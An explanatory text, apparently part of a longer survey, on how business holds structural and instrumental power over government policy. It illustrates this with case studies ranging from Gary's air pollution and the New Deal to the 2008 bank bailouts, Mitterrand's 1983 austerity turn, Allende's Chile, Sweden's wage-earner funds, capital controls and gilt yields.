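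A holder of power can lack intent and still have a choice. Lukes and Haglund count inaction as power only if the holder could feasibly have acted and could be held responsible for not acting. Inaction can be a sign of strength, as when the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Cornelia Woll later found that banks gained from inaction during bailouts. Przeworski and Wallerstein's definition of popular sovereignty also depends on the owner having a choice.

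Abizadeh does not impose this requirement. He describes a bedridden mafia boss who can no longer punish anyone, but whose men are so used to serving him that they still carry out his wishes. Lindblom's 1982 argument also holds even if competition leaves a firm no choice. The difference matters for blame. Abizadeh suggests that people who hold structural power without having chosen anything may deserve criticism for their preferences, but that the state should perhaps not punish them.

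Almost everyone in the luck debate assumes that only agents hold power. Dowding calls it a mistake to attribute power to structures, and Barry defines power as the ability to get people to do what you want. A market has no wants, so it cannot have power in this sense. In Lindblom's account of the market as a prison, nobody directs the combined effect of owners' separate decisions, so there is no agent to hold the power.

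Abizadeh accepts that structures may have causal power, but treats this as a different concept from the power he defines. A mountain range can make trade between two valleys difficult without having power over the traders. His definition covers only holders with preferences, and a firm run by AI may or may not qualify.

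## Case studies of how policies were made or dropped

If the finance minister's files survive, and the minister and two advisers agree to talk, a researcher can try process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from interviews, minutes and drafts to learn why officials chose as they did. The researcher first works out what evidence to expect under each explanation. If the minister dropped the tax for fear of losing investment, someone probably forecast a fall in investment beforehand, and an early draft may have included a deduction to reduce the tax's effect on investment. If the minister feared the voters, there may be polls. If a donor intervened, the minister's diary may record a meeting shortly before the draft changed.

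The date of a piece of evidence matters a great deal. A forecast that a minister ordered after dropping a tax looks more like an excuse than a reason. A memo to colleagues written at the time is usually better evidence than an interview ten years later, when the minister has a reputation to protect.

### U.S. Steel and the air in Gary

Matthew Crenson's book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) was an early attempt to study a nondecision. It compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had very dirty air. East Chicago adopted rules on air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies.

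Crenson found that for years U.S. Steel took no side on air pollution in Gary. One campaigner complained that its executives would agree that the air was terrible and then do nothing either way, when an open fight might have got somewhere. Local leaders expected the company to object, so few raised the matter. When Gary wrote its rules, the drafters took account of what they thought U.S. Steel would accept. Crenson also used interviews with leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, even among cities with similarly dirty air.

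Critics answered that inaction has other explanations. Gary's residents may have thought the jobs were worth the smoke. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it acted. Crenson himself thought this mattered, because a party that wins votes by handing out favours gains little from clean air, which it cannot reserve for its supporters. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) asks why New Jersey controlled air pollution much better than Ohio after the Second World War. Both states were heavily industrial and worried about staying competitive, and Ohio had been a pioneer in pollution control. Szymanski looks for the answer in the institutions each state had inherited.

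Crenson's evidence also doesn't show what Gary's leaders feared, because a reputation for power can cover both structural and instrumental power. U.S. Steel could hardly move its steelworks, but it could have built its next furnace in another town, which would be structural power. It could also have backed the leaders' opponents at the next election, which would be instrumental power.

### American social policy before and during the New Deal

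In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) examined why the United States had so little social insurance before the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. Until then, the states made most social policy, and firms could move between states far more easily than between countries. State commissions repeatedly gave the danger to local business as their reason for delaying reform. To check the commissions' explanation, Hacker and Pierson worked out what else should be true if fear of harming local business was holding the states back.

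Most of the laws that passed cost local firms little, as the structural power argument predicts. Laws to compensate injured workers spread quickly from 1910, with support from employers who found lawsuits over injuries expensive and unpredictable. Fifteen states set minimum wages for women, but Massachusetts was the only one in the industrial Midwest and Northeast, and it relied on publicity for enforcement. By 1929 no state had health, unemployment or old-age insurance. Six had old-age pensions, which together reached about 1,000 people.

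The states were willing to spend on things investors liked. Between 1902 and 1927, spending on schools and roads rose from 41.5% to 52.1% of the state and local total, while spending on public welfare fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. Reformers also did better in places with little industry to lose. Montana, for example, was the only state where most counties agreed to pay old-age pensions.

Reformers and officials also spent years trying to get states to pass the same laws at the same time, so that no state could undercut the others. Officials who were only using competition as an excuse would have had little reason to do this, though campaigners outside government did much of the work.

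The Depression weakened businesses' threat to take their investment elsewhere, partly because private investment had already collapsed, as Block had also pointed out. Hacker and Pierson thought it mattered more that decisions moved from the states to the federal government. A firm could escape an Ohio tax by moving to Indiana, but it would pay a federal tax in either state.

The Social Security Act of 1935 spread unemployment insurance by taxing employers' payrolls in every state, at 3% from 1938, and letting employers subtract what they paid into an approved state unemployment fund, up to 90% of the tax. A firm with a taxable payroll of $100,000 therefore owed $3,000 whether or not its state had a fund, but with a fund, up to $2,700 of that stayed in the state instead of going to Washington. A state could no longer attract firms by refusing to insure their workers. Only Wisconsin had introduced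 unemployment insurance before the Act was close to passing, but by the middle of 1937 every state had a law. This fits Hacker and Pierson's account well, although the states had an obvious financial reason to claim the money.

Business lost instrumental power in the same years. Its Republican allies did badly in the elections of 1932 and 1934, while unions and campaigns for old-age pensions grew. The New Deal therefore cannot show how much the move to Washington achieved by itself. The comparison between states has a similar problem, because industrial states had more to lose from reform and also more manufacturers to lobby against it. The attempts at joint action and the rapid spread of unemployment insurance are better evidence because they are harder to explain by lobbying.

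Executives' private remarks suggest that business did not shape the Social Security Act, although some executives supported it and some historians have concluded that business did shape it. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a group of employers that members of a business council advising the government almost unanimously wanted to oppose unemployment insurance, but were inclined to support it because they hoped to make it bearable. The employers on another advisory council, which dealt with the bill itself, backed two changes to unemployment insurance and lost on both. Business did keep some structural power. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, recalled that worries about alarming business were one reason for phasing in the payroll taxes over three years.

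The political scientist Peter Swenson argues that reformers designed the Act so that business would come to like it. By 1939, only 17.3% of executives in a Fortune survey wanted to repeal it. Hacker and Pierson reply that firms may simply have adapted to a law they could not undo. A researcher who started from the 1939 survey could easily conclude that business had shaped the law when it had actually been defeated.

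### Telling structural from instrumental power

Hacker and Pierson inferred what officials feared largely from the laws they passed, while Tasha Fairfield interviewed officials. *The Politics of Revenue-Raising Tax Reform in Latin America* (Fairfield 2010) examines 82 tax proposals in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia, along with reforms that officials thought important but never proposed. Fairfield argues that interviews can reveal structural power over the agenda, which some scholars had dismissed as impossible to observe, by showing whether officials ruled out a reform because they expected investment to fall.

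Such an expectation, and signs that officials acted on it, are evidence of structural power. Evidence of instrumental power includes ties to decision-makers, such as links with political parties or regular consultation, and resources such as unity, expertise, media access and money. In either case, the researcher also has to find signs that the power affected the decision, because a business association may have excellent contacts and still lose.

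An exit threat is credible only if investors have both the ability and a reason to leave. As in the formal models, whether they have a reason depends on what the reform would cost them and what else they could do with their money. Officials who wrongly expect investors to leave will still drop the reform. If officials fail to foresee a fall in investment, structural power has no effect at first, but the fall may later force them to amend or repeal the reform.

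Credibility also depends on the policy. After Argentina's economic crisis of 2001, the government gave tax inspectors access to bank records, which banks and investors had prevented in the 1990s. But it still did not tax the interest on deposits, partly because it feared how depositors would react. In the same years it repeatedly raised taxes on farm exports, because soy was so profitable that farmers would keep growing it. Structural power was therefore strong over the tax on interest but weak over the taxes on farm exports.

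A low company tax does not prove that a government feared capital would leave. Chile's rate was still only 17% in 2009, but Fairfield found in *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* that business had little structural power over this tax at the time. It had strong instrumental power through its unity and its ties to right-wing parties, which could block tax increases in the Senate. Fairfield also points out that Argentina raised its company tax from 20% to 35% even though capital could leave easily.

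Lobbying can make officials more afraid of losing investment, and that fear can in turn give business more access to them. Lucio Gutiérrez, for example, ran for president of Ecuador as a leftist, then tried to calm investors by appointing a finance minister whom business supported.

When firms stop investing or producing, Fairfield asks whether each would have gained by carrying on. If the reform has made production unprofitable, each firm stops for its own reasons and the power is structural. If production is still profitable, the firms must be protesting together, which is instrumental power. A government can often wait out a protest, because it costs the participants money every day.

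In *How does business power operate?*, Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022) argue that this division is too rigid, since both kinds of power work partly by shaping what policymakers believe. This is a fair point about how power builds up over years, but a government that wants to reduce business power still needs to know which kind it faces.

### Chile's tax reform of 2014

Michelle Bachelet became president of Chile in March 2014 and soon proposed a large tax reform to pay for education and reduce inequality. According to Fairfield, business owners in the richest 1% received at least 22% of national income but paid an average effective tax rate of about 15%. The bill would have raised the company tax from 20% to 25%. It would also have taxed owners each year on profits they left in their companies, ending their ability to defer that tax. Business warned that investment would fall and unemployment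 would rise. In July the government agreed to a compromise that let owners keep deferring their personal tax under an alternative system with a company rate of 27%.

The bill followed mass student protests over education and inequality in 2011 and 2012, which Fairfield argues broke business's implicit veto over taxes. Even the right-wing government before Bachelet's had raised the company tax. Fairfield and Garay (2017), in *Redistribution under the Right in Latin America*, attribute such reforms by the right to competition for poorer voters and pressure from social movements. But no comparable mobilisation supported the bill itself in 2014, which gave business room to win concessions. Fairfield attributes these concessions largely to structural power.

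Several facts support this reading. Growth was slowing, so warnings about investment were easier to believe. Bachelet's coalition had a majority in both houses, so business could no longer rely on right-wing senators to stop a tax increase. The government gave way on tax deferral, which business said firms needed to finance investment. However, some moderates in the coalition also had doubts about the bill, and business campaigned publicly against it.

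A student leader called business's bargaining position "disgraceful for a democracy". The remark shows how the bill's supporters saw the threat, but not whether the finance ministry believed it. The best evidence of that would be an internal ministry forecast linking lower investment to the provisions the ministry later changed.

### The bank rescues of 2008

The size of a sector is a poor measure of its power. Argentina's farm exporters were vital to the economy, but their taxes still rose year after year. The bank HSBC, by contrast, gained leverage over the British government partly because Britain was a small part of its business. The political scientist Kevin Young (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis*, suggests calling large firms and sectors "structurally prominent". Researchers can identify them by assets, revenue or workforce, then test whether policy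 favours them.

After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments offered to buy shares in other banks to keep them from collapsing. Weak banks had to accept. Healthy banks did not want the state as a shareholder, but governments wanted them to take part. If only weak banks took the money, taking it would mark a bank as weak, and taxpayers would own shares only in the worst banks.

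*Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) uses memoirs, official records and interviews with senior policymakers to compare the American and British bank bailouts of 2008. On 13 October, the American treasury secretary, Hank Paulson, summoned the heads of the nine largest banks. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said they would call the next day to tell the bank that it was short of capital. All nine banks took the money. In Britain, HSBC refused, threatened to go to court, and sent its UK manager instead of its chief executive to meetings with the chancellor. British officials said in interviews that they had no means of forcing it to accept.

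| Country | Large healthy banks, with share of income from home market | Did all major banks take state capital? | Estimated result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo 100%, JP Morgan 75% | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | Crédit Mutuel 94% | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
| Britain | HSBC 22% | No | Loss of $14 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank 27% | No | Loss of $55 billion |

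Culpepper and Reinke explain the pattern by how much of a bank's business its home regulators could damage if it refused. American regulators could damage nearly all of Wells Fargo's business, whereas British regulators could damage only about a fifth of HSBC's. HSBC could therefore refuse without leaving Britain or even threatening to. If lobbying had decided the outcome, the opposite would have happened, since American banks had more political money and better access to the treasury.

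Hacker and Pierson had thought that structural power mainly sets the agenda, while instrumental power determines the details of a policy. HSBC's refusal shows that structural power can also determine details, and that a firm can use it deliberately. British ministers had not anticipated the refusal, and learned the limits of their power only after making their request.

Britain asked for a yearly dividend of 12%, against 5% in the United States, and these worse terms alone might explain why HSBC refused. Culpepper and Reinke answer that the American government also took warrants, which let it buy shares later at crisis prices, so the real cost to a healthy bank was similar. Barclays is harder to reconcile with their argument, because it depended much more on Britain than HSBC did but also avoided state capital, by raising money in the Middle East. They think it could do this only because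 HSBC's refusal had already ended the plan for every bank to take part. The order of events supports them, but this is still a judgment about what would have happened if HSBC had agreed.

Their explanation accounts better for which banks took part than for how much taxpayers lost. The gap between the American gain and the British loss was more than $20 billion. The American government made about $3 billion of its gain from warrants in three banks that had not needed capital. Even if HSBC had paid the British government as much as those three banks together, most of the gap would have remained. The gap was probably so large because the British government had bought into banks with very large losses.

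Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, argues that banks gained most where they did not act together. French banks talked to one another daily, designed a joint lending scheme with the government and accepted state capital together. Danish banks paid into a shared fund that dealt with failing banks. Irish banks approached the government alone or in pairs, and never agreed to share the cost. By Woll's figures for 2011, the bank rescue had earned Denmark 0.3% of its national income and cost Ireland 22.3%. She likens the negotiations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Because a government cannot let the banking system collapse, it has to pay if the banks do nothing.

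Woll agrees with Culpepper and Reinke that lobbying does not explain the differences, and that governments' dependence on banks was the background to every rescue. Both studies describe how Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, undermined a joint German solution by publicly ruling out state money for his bank. Culpepper and Reinke attribute this to the bank's foreign income. Woll puts more weight on the division of German banking into commercial, cooperative and savings banks, which had little solidarity with one another. Both explanations may be right, since Deutsche Bank could refuse more easily because of its foreign income, and the divisions made it harder for the other banks to hold the plan together.

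The Irish case makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Culpepper and Reinke's does not apply, because no healthy international bank blocked a joint plan there. Woll's does, but Irish banks also had losses that were enormous for such a small economy, and some deceived the government about their condition. They probably could not have paid for much of their own rescue even if they had been well organised. Their shareholders lost nearly everything despite the banks' inaction, so the main winners were the banks' creditors.

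Banks' ability to organise may itself depend on where they earn their money. French banks perhaps cooperated because they could not risk offending the French government, and the American banks acted together only because Paulson made them. Dependence on the home market would then be the deeper cause, and coordination would be one of its effects.

### Chosen cases and convenient excuses

Case studies can show how officials reasoned, including mistakes that can't be seen from the outcome alone. Without interviews, for instance, the British bank rescue might look like a plan ministers designed to suit HSBC.

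Researchers often choose cases because something dramatic happened. Crenson picked Gary partly because one company dominated it, and few towns are like that. Governments arranged the bank rescues within weeks, under threat of collapse, so these may be a poor guide to how ordinary budgets are set. Studying cases where business lost helps. Babic and colleagues, for example, examine a Dutch plan to abolish a tax on dividends, which would have benefited several multinationals but was dropped in 2018. Fairfield's approach is better still, because it covers reforms that passed, failed or were never proposed. But her list of unproposed reforms depends on officials remembering them, and it cannot include a tax that nobody thought of.

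Officials may also blame investors for decisions they wanted to make anyway. A minister who never liked a tax can tell disappointed supporters that it would have driven firms abroad. This explanation sounds better than admitting to a change of mind or a friendship with a donor, and it is hard to disprove because the tax never took effect. Researchers can find the real motive in private papers only if the minister was more honest with colleagues than with supporters.

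Officials' responses to the threat are often better evidence of their motives than their statements. A minister who really wants the tax might try to design it to spare new investment, or try to persuade neighbouring countries to adopt the same rate. If the neighbours raise their taxes and the minister still does nothing, fear of losing firms to them was probably not the main reason for the inaction.

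## Historical cases of capital flight and investment strikes

Investors' reactions can't be observed when a minister drops a tax early, but some governments have gone ahead with policies that investors disliked. The reactions show up in figures for foreign reserves, exchange rates and investment. The best-known examples are France in 1983, Chile in 1973 and Sweden's attempt to give workers ownership of large companies. Investors' reactions only partly explain what happened in each case. Foreign governments also intervened in two of these countries, some business owners organised politically, and the programmes caused problems of their own.

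### France, 1981 to 1983

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981 on a promise to reduce unemployment. His government raised the minimum wage and social benefits, hired 170,000 public employees, and nationalised large banks and manufacturers. Less than two years later it was cutting spending to protect the franc.

The stimulus was fairly small. Eloire (2020), in *France's 1983 “turn toward austerity” as a regulatory process*, puts it at 1.7% of GDP, against 2.3% for a right-wing government's stimulus in 1975. But France was expanding while its customers were in recession. In 1982 its economy grew by 2.5%, while the American economy shrank by 1.8% and the West German one by 0.4%. France imported more and exported less, so its trade deficit grew from 0.8% of GDP in 1981 to 2.1% in 1982, when inflation was still 11.8%.

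This mattered because France belonged to the European Monetary System, whose members kept their currencies within 2.25% of agreed rates against one another. If the franc fell to its limit, the Bank of France had to buy francs with its foreign currency reserves. If the reserves ran out, France would have to either leave the system or devalue by agreeing a lower rate with the other members.

Selling francs just before the March 1983 devaluation was a fairly safe bet. A company that changed 100 million francs into marks could soon have bought back about 108 million francs, because the franc went down by 2.5% and the mark went up by 5.5%. Without a devaluation, it would have lost little more than some interest. Even a company that never speculated could protect itself by paying its German suppliers early, or by waiting to change its export earnings into francs. Nobody had to organise this, although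 each company had more reason to sell francs if it expected others to do the same.

| Date | Cut in the franc's agreed rate | Economic measures around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1981 | 3% | Freeze on 15 billion francs of spending |
| 12 June 1982 | 5.75% | Temporary price and wage freeze, limit on the budget deficit |
| 21 March 1983 | 2.5% | Cut of 65 billion francs in domestic demand |

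*Austerity for France*, a newspaper report from June 1982, called the second package tougher than anything the previous conservative government had imposed, and said union members jeered the prime minister when he announced the wage freeze.

Élisabeth Guigou, one of Mitterrand's advisers, wrote in a memo that by the end of 1982 France's reserves consisted entirely of borrowed money. Eloire and Dallery found the memo in the presidential archives (*Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux*, 2023). In another memo, Guigou put the country's net debt for 1982 at between $9 billion and $12 billion.

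There is less evidence of an investment strike. Business investment fell by 2% in the year to the third quarter of 1981, but the sharpest quarterly fall, of 1.7%, came before the election. Investment had been weak since the mid-1970s, when profits fell. Eloire and Dallery suggest that this longer decline could be called an investment strike, but it began while the right was in power.

Organised business pressure also seems to have mattered little. Eloire identified 34 people who took part in the government's internal debate over the policy, and none represented the employers' federation. Jean Riboud, head of the oil services company Schlumberger, had access to Mitterrand, but he argued against austerity because he wanted to free French firms from European constraints.

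The advisers' fear of the markets is much better documented. Six of these 34 people favoured austerity in 1981, and 21 did in 1983. Guigou warned that further stimulus would lead to "cardiac arrest" within six months. Her colleague François-Xavier Stasse thought that within eighteen months it would force France to turn to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency. Both wrote these predictions down at the time.

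Eloire and Dallery think the advisers exaggerated the danger. A devaluation immediately makes imports more expensive, but buyers may take a year or more to change their habits, so the trade deficit grows before it shrinks. By 1983 France's trade was almost back in balance. They argue that the government could have waited for growth to return abroad. But the austerity measures of June 1982 had also slowed the French economy and reduced imports, so the recovery in trade does not show that France could safely have kept spending.

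Foreign governments also narrowed Mitterrand's options. High American interest rates helped push up the dollar, which according to *Le tournant de 1983* rose from 5.44 francs in 1981 to 7.61 in 1983 and made imported energy more expensive. In March 1983 West Germany agreed to raise the value of the mark, which spared France a larger devaluation. Fulla (2023), in *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was*, describes the third austerity package as what France gave in return for that concession. Mitterrand could have taken the franc out of the European Monetary System and let it fall. But he told an aide in February 1983 that he was torn between building Europe and social justice, so investors were not his only reason for staying in.

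Fulla argues that austerity began in late 1981, well before the 1983 turn. The defeat was also partial, since the government kept its main social reforms, including retirement at 60 and a fifth week of paid holiday, and the nationalised companies stayed state-owned until the right returned to power in 1986.

### Chile, 1970 to 1973

Salvador Allende took office in November 1970 with inflation at 35% and foreign reserves of about $400 million, according to the Library of Congress's *The Popular Unity Government, 1970-73*. His government raised wages, spent heavily, controlled prices and nationalised the copper mines. For a year this seemed to work, as idle factories reopened, output grew quickly and inflation fell to around 20%.

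According to *Chile*, an anthology compiled after the coup, the country's money supply more than doubled during 1971. By early 1972 there was no spare capacity, so extra spending pushed up prices instead of output. By June 1972 reserves were $28 million below zero. The anthology's two estimates of inflation are 78% and 163% for 1972, and 528% and 650% for 1973.

Much of Chile's economic crisis under Allende would probably have happened even if investors had stayed calm. Edwards (2023), in *The Debauchery of Currency and Inflation*, argues that the inflation was predictable, and that the price controls meant to contain it caused shortages and black markets, which turned the middle class against Allende. Espinosa and Véjar (2025), in *Macroeconomic populism in Chile*, also trace the crisis to the lax policies of 1970 and 1971. By 1973 the budget deficit was above 23% of GDP.

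A fall in the price of copper also contributed. *Chile* reports that the price dropped from 76 cents a pound in 1970 to 48 cents in 1972. The country was mining around 700,000 tonnes (about 1.5 billion pounds) a year, so this fall would cut annual earnings by more than $400 million. Chile's entire loss of reserves was about the same size, so that loss alone is poor evidence of capital flight.

But investors did react on their own. After the election in September 1970, savers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and some wealthy Chileans moved money abroad before Allende took office. Owners who expected the state to seize their factories had little reason to buy new machines. The Library of Congress' *Economic Crisis and the Military Coup* reports that production and investment were falling steeply by September 1973.

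Other businesses acted together in October 1972, when truck owners began a 23-day strike that shopkeepers and professionals joined. Allende responded by bringing military officers into his cabinet. Many of the truckers owned only one or two vehicles and gave up income every day they stayed off the road. Their leverage was instrumental because it came from organised protest.

The American government tried to worsen Chile's economic problems. President Richard Nixon told the CIA to make the economy "scream", and annual American aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971. Loans from other countries replaced part of the lost foreign credit. A Senate inquiry later found that the CIA had spent $8 million on covert action in Chile during the three years before the coup. Some of the money went to private groups that supported the strikers.

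Investors made the crisis in Chile worse before the army overthrew Allende in September 1973, but nobody can say whether he would have stayed in power otherwise. Chile is therefore weaker evidence for structural power than its fame suggests, although Block drew on it for his account of business confidence.

### Sweden, 1975 to 1983

The Swedish case involved no such crisis. On 27 August 1975, the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues, Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond, presented a plan to move much of Swedish industry gradually into collective ownership. Each year, larger companies would give union-controlled funds newly issued shares worth a fifth of their profits. The main union federation endorsed the plan at its 1976 congress.

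No cash would leave the companies, but existing owners' stakes would shrink, and would shrink fastest in the most profitable companies. If a company earned 10% a year on the value of its shares, the funds would receive new shares worth 2% of the company each year and would own half of it after about 35 years. At a profit rate of 20%, they would own half after about 18 years.

The Social Democrats lost the 1976 election after 44 years in government. Dissent's *Sweden* names the funds and nuclear power as the two new issues in the campaign, so the defeat can't be attributed to the plan alone. The party returned to power in 1982 and passed a much weaker law in December 1983. The law created five funds, financed by special taxes on profits and payrolls, and limited each to 8% of the votes in a listed company.

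Investors had little opportunity to block Sweden's original plan for wage-earner funds by moving money abroad, because the country kept controls on capital outflows until 1989. The government had devalued the krona by 16% in October 1982, which raised exporters' profits, and share prices climbed steeply in 1983 as parliament prepared to vote on the funds. No foreign government played a notable part. The original plan could not have caused inflation or a trade deficit, since it never took effect.

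Swedish business organised against the wage-earner funds on a scale the country had rarely seen. Westerberg (2020) used previously closed archives to document its publicity campaigns, research funding, newspaper subsidies and political donations. On 4 October 1983 tens of thousands of people marched against the funds in Stockholm; the organisers counted 100,000. This was instrumental power, and business might have needed less of it if owners could easily have moved their companies elsewhere.

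The campaign against Sweden's wage-earner funds may still get too much credit. *Wage-Earner Funds in Sweden* (del Rosal, 2025) points out that part of the Social Democratic movement also rejected the plan. The finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, had doubts himself, and during the parliamentary debate a photographer captured a rude rhyme he had written about the funds. Feldt wanted higher profits to encourage investment, so the government's dependence on private owners may have influenced him without any threat from them. He also had ordinary political reasons to dislike the plan, and it is hard to know which mattered more.

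Sweden's 1983 wage-earner funds lasted until a centre-right government dismantled them in 1991. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found in *Swedish wage-earner funds* that the funds generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over companies. Westerberg concludes in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* that they fell slightly short of those targets, partly because businesses were hostile to the funds.

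### Coordinated and uncoordinated strikes

A government's options depend on whether investors coordinate. Allende could negotiate with the Chilean truckers because they had leaders and demands, but the companies selling francs had no spokesman, so Mitterrand's advisers had to guess what would satisfy them.

In their study of the Obama years, Young and colleagues argue that scholars have overemphasised donations and lobbying, and stress instead the structural power of large banks and corporations. They argue that a deliberate "capital strike" can affect legislation, appointments and the enforcement of laws, and that a threat or a hint about falling business confidence is sometimes enough.

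Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) lists layoffs, moving jobs and money abroad, and refusing loans as forms such a strike can take. The list is very broad, since banks also refuse loans to people who may not repay them, and companies lay off workers when sales fall. After the financial crisis of 2008, many American companies had cash but too few customers to justify a new plant. An executive who had already decided not to build might still use the occasion to ask for a tax cut.

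A company's public demands therefore do not prove that it is on an investment strike. By Fairfield's test, the company would have to be postponing a project that it still expected to be profitable. Internal investment plans might contain evidence of this, but companies seldom publish them. Without such evidence, it is safer to say that business used a slump to gain leverage than that it caused the slump, though politicians may feel the same pressure in either case.

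### Indonesia and its oil

*Power in Motion*, a 1996 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, follows Indonesia through several changes in its dependence on investors. Winters argues that policy after 1965 responded to the people who controlled mobile capital, most of all when the government had little money of its own.

When General Suharto took power in Indonesia in the mid-1960s, prices were rising by several hundred per cent a year and the state was almost bankrupt. His government passed a law in 1967 that offered foreign investors generous tax breaks. After oil prices soared in 1973 and 1974, the government could pay for its own projects with oil revenue, and it tightened the rules on foreign companies. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, it loosened many of these rules and began to court investors again.

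Vogel's objection calls for this kind of comparison, because the government's dependence changed while the same man stayed in charge. Oil prices depended mostly on events outside Indonesia, so business could not have lobbied for the change. The comparison is imperfect because cheaper oil also gave more influence to foreign lenders and to Indonesian economists who had wanted freer markets all along. But investors' demands for easier rules cannot by themselves explain the pattern, since investors presumably made the same demands during the oil boom.

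### Governments that limited exit

During the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, refused to adopt an IMF programme. The ringgit had fallen from about 2.5 per dollar to around 4. In September 1998 the government fixed it at 3.80, ended ringgit trading abroad, and made foreigners who sold Malaysian shares keep the money in the country for a year. It could then cut interest rates without setting off another fall in the currency. In February 1999 it replaced the one-year wait with a tax on money taken out.

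Malaysia recovered quickly, but so did South Korea and Thailand, which had accepted IMF programmes and did not impose such controls. Kaplan and Rodrik (2002), in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, argue that comparing the three countries by calendar date is misleading because in the summer of 1998 the crisis was easing in South Korea and Thailand but still worsening in Malaysia. They therefore compared the countries at similar stages of the crisis, matching Malaysia after September 1998 with the others after they had turned to the IMF. On this comparison, Malaysia's policies brought a faster recovery and smaller falls in employment and real wages.

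Because Malaysia started later, it may have recovered in a better world economy, as the United States cut interest rates that autumn. Comparing countries at similar stages cannot fully remove this advantage. Rodrik concludes that the controls worked very well if the realistic alternative was an IMF programme, which leaves open whether a milder policy would have worked as well.

The Cato Institute's *Case against Capital Controls*, written from a free-market position, says that the controls shielded a corrupt government and that Malaysia afterwards had trouble attracting foreign direct investment. The government used its new freedom partly to rescue local companies, some with ties to the ruling party. Although Malaysia resisted foreign investors and the IMF, many domestic business owners gained.

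During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Suharto's government in Indonesia let capital move freely out of the country. Many of its wealthy supporters held money that they could move to Singapore, and capital controls would have prevented this. A government may therefore be least willing to restrict capital flight when its own allies want to move their money abroad.

Iceland imposed capital controls with the IMF's agreement. The country's three largest banks, with assets worth around ten times its annual output, collapsed in October 2008, and over the year the krona lost about half its value against the euro. Foreigners still held krona assets worth around 40% of GDP. If they had all sold at once, the currency would have fallen much further, increasing the debts of the many Icelandic households with loans tied to foreign currencies or inflation. In November the government stopped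 most of this money from leaving.

Capital controls gave Iceland time. The government let foreign creditors bear much of the banks' losses and delayed most budget cuts until 2010. Unemployment peaked at about 9%, and growth returned in 2011. But most of the controls lasted until March 2017, although the government had expected to need them for about two years. Companies needed permission for many ordinary transfers, and pension funds could not freely buy foreign assets, so more of the country's savings went into its own small economy.

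Both countries imposed strict controls after a lot of money had left, and neither was trying to take wealth from domestic owners. Their experience shows that a government can limit capital flight and keep its policy for several years, but not that Allende could have done the same. Controls can keep a factory owner's savings in the country, but they cannot make the owner buy new machines, and they do not pay for imports when export earnings fall. Allende had strict currency controls, and France tightened its own in March 1983 by limiting how much money tourists could take abroad.

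### How cases become famous

France, Chile and Sweden are famous cases, but they cannot show how often investors defeat a government, because a retreat that brings devaluation and resignations attracts more attention than a tax increase that slightly raises revenue. Suppose forty governments sharply raise taxes on business owners, and capital flight forces eight of them to retreat. Investors have won one time in five, but they seem to win every time if historians study only those eight. Right-wing governments are vulnerable too, although the famous cases give the opposite impression. In 2022, investors forced a tax-cutting Conservative government in Britain to retreat.

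A single case can still show that investors can influence government policy, and how they do it. France provides the best evidence of the three cases because its archives show that officials worried about the reserves before they changed policy. However, the government's choice to keep a fixed exchange rate added to investors' influence.

Famous cases can also make investors look weaker than they are. If another hundred governments wanted the same tax but gave it up for fear of capital flight, they would appear in neither the eight retreats nor the thirty-two successes. Counting every government that tried the tax would correct the error of making investors look too strong, but it would still miss the governments that were too afraid to try.

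## Bond markets and credit-rating agencies

Governments depend on lenders as well as on companies. They borrow by selling bonds, which usually pay a fixed sum each year and return the loan on a set date. Investors trade these bonds among themselves. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so when investors sell and the price falls, the yield rises. The government must then offer roughly that higher yield on its next bonds. Bond prices show investors' reactions minute by minute, whereas historians of capital flight often have only monthly figures for reserves.

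### How a rise in yields reaches the budget

The market in British government bonds, or gilts, is worth £2.9 trillion, according to Bruce's July 2026 Reuters analysis, *UK's Burnham vows discipline on fiscal rules he may need to bend*. If yields rose by one percentage point and stayed there, Britain would eventually pay about £29 billion a year more in interest.

Higher interest rates raise a government's interest bill slowly, because a bond sold at 2% goes on paying 2% until it matures. The government pays the higher rate only on new bonds, which it sells to repay old ones and to cover new borrowing. EconoTimes' *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says* (2026) puts planned gilt sales at £250.6 billion. At that pace, a one-point rise adds about £2.5 billion a year to the interest bill after one year of sales, £5 billion after two and £7.5 billion after three.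 These figures are simplified, since some gilts pay interest linked to inflation. Britain is better protected than the other members of the G7 group of large rich economies, because its debt has an average maturity of just under 14 years, against six to nine for theirs, according to a paper that the IMF published in July 2026.

Britain's fiscal rules may force the government to respond to higher yields long before most of the extra interest falls due. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, has to show that tax revenue will cover day-to-day spending in a target year about three years away, and the official forecast takes account of current yields. In October 2026 the chancellor met this rule with £15 billion to spare. A further one-point rise in yields would use up about half of that margin, so the chancellor might have to announce tax rises or spending cuts at the next Budget.

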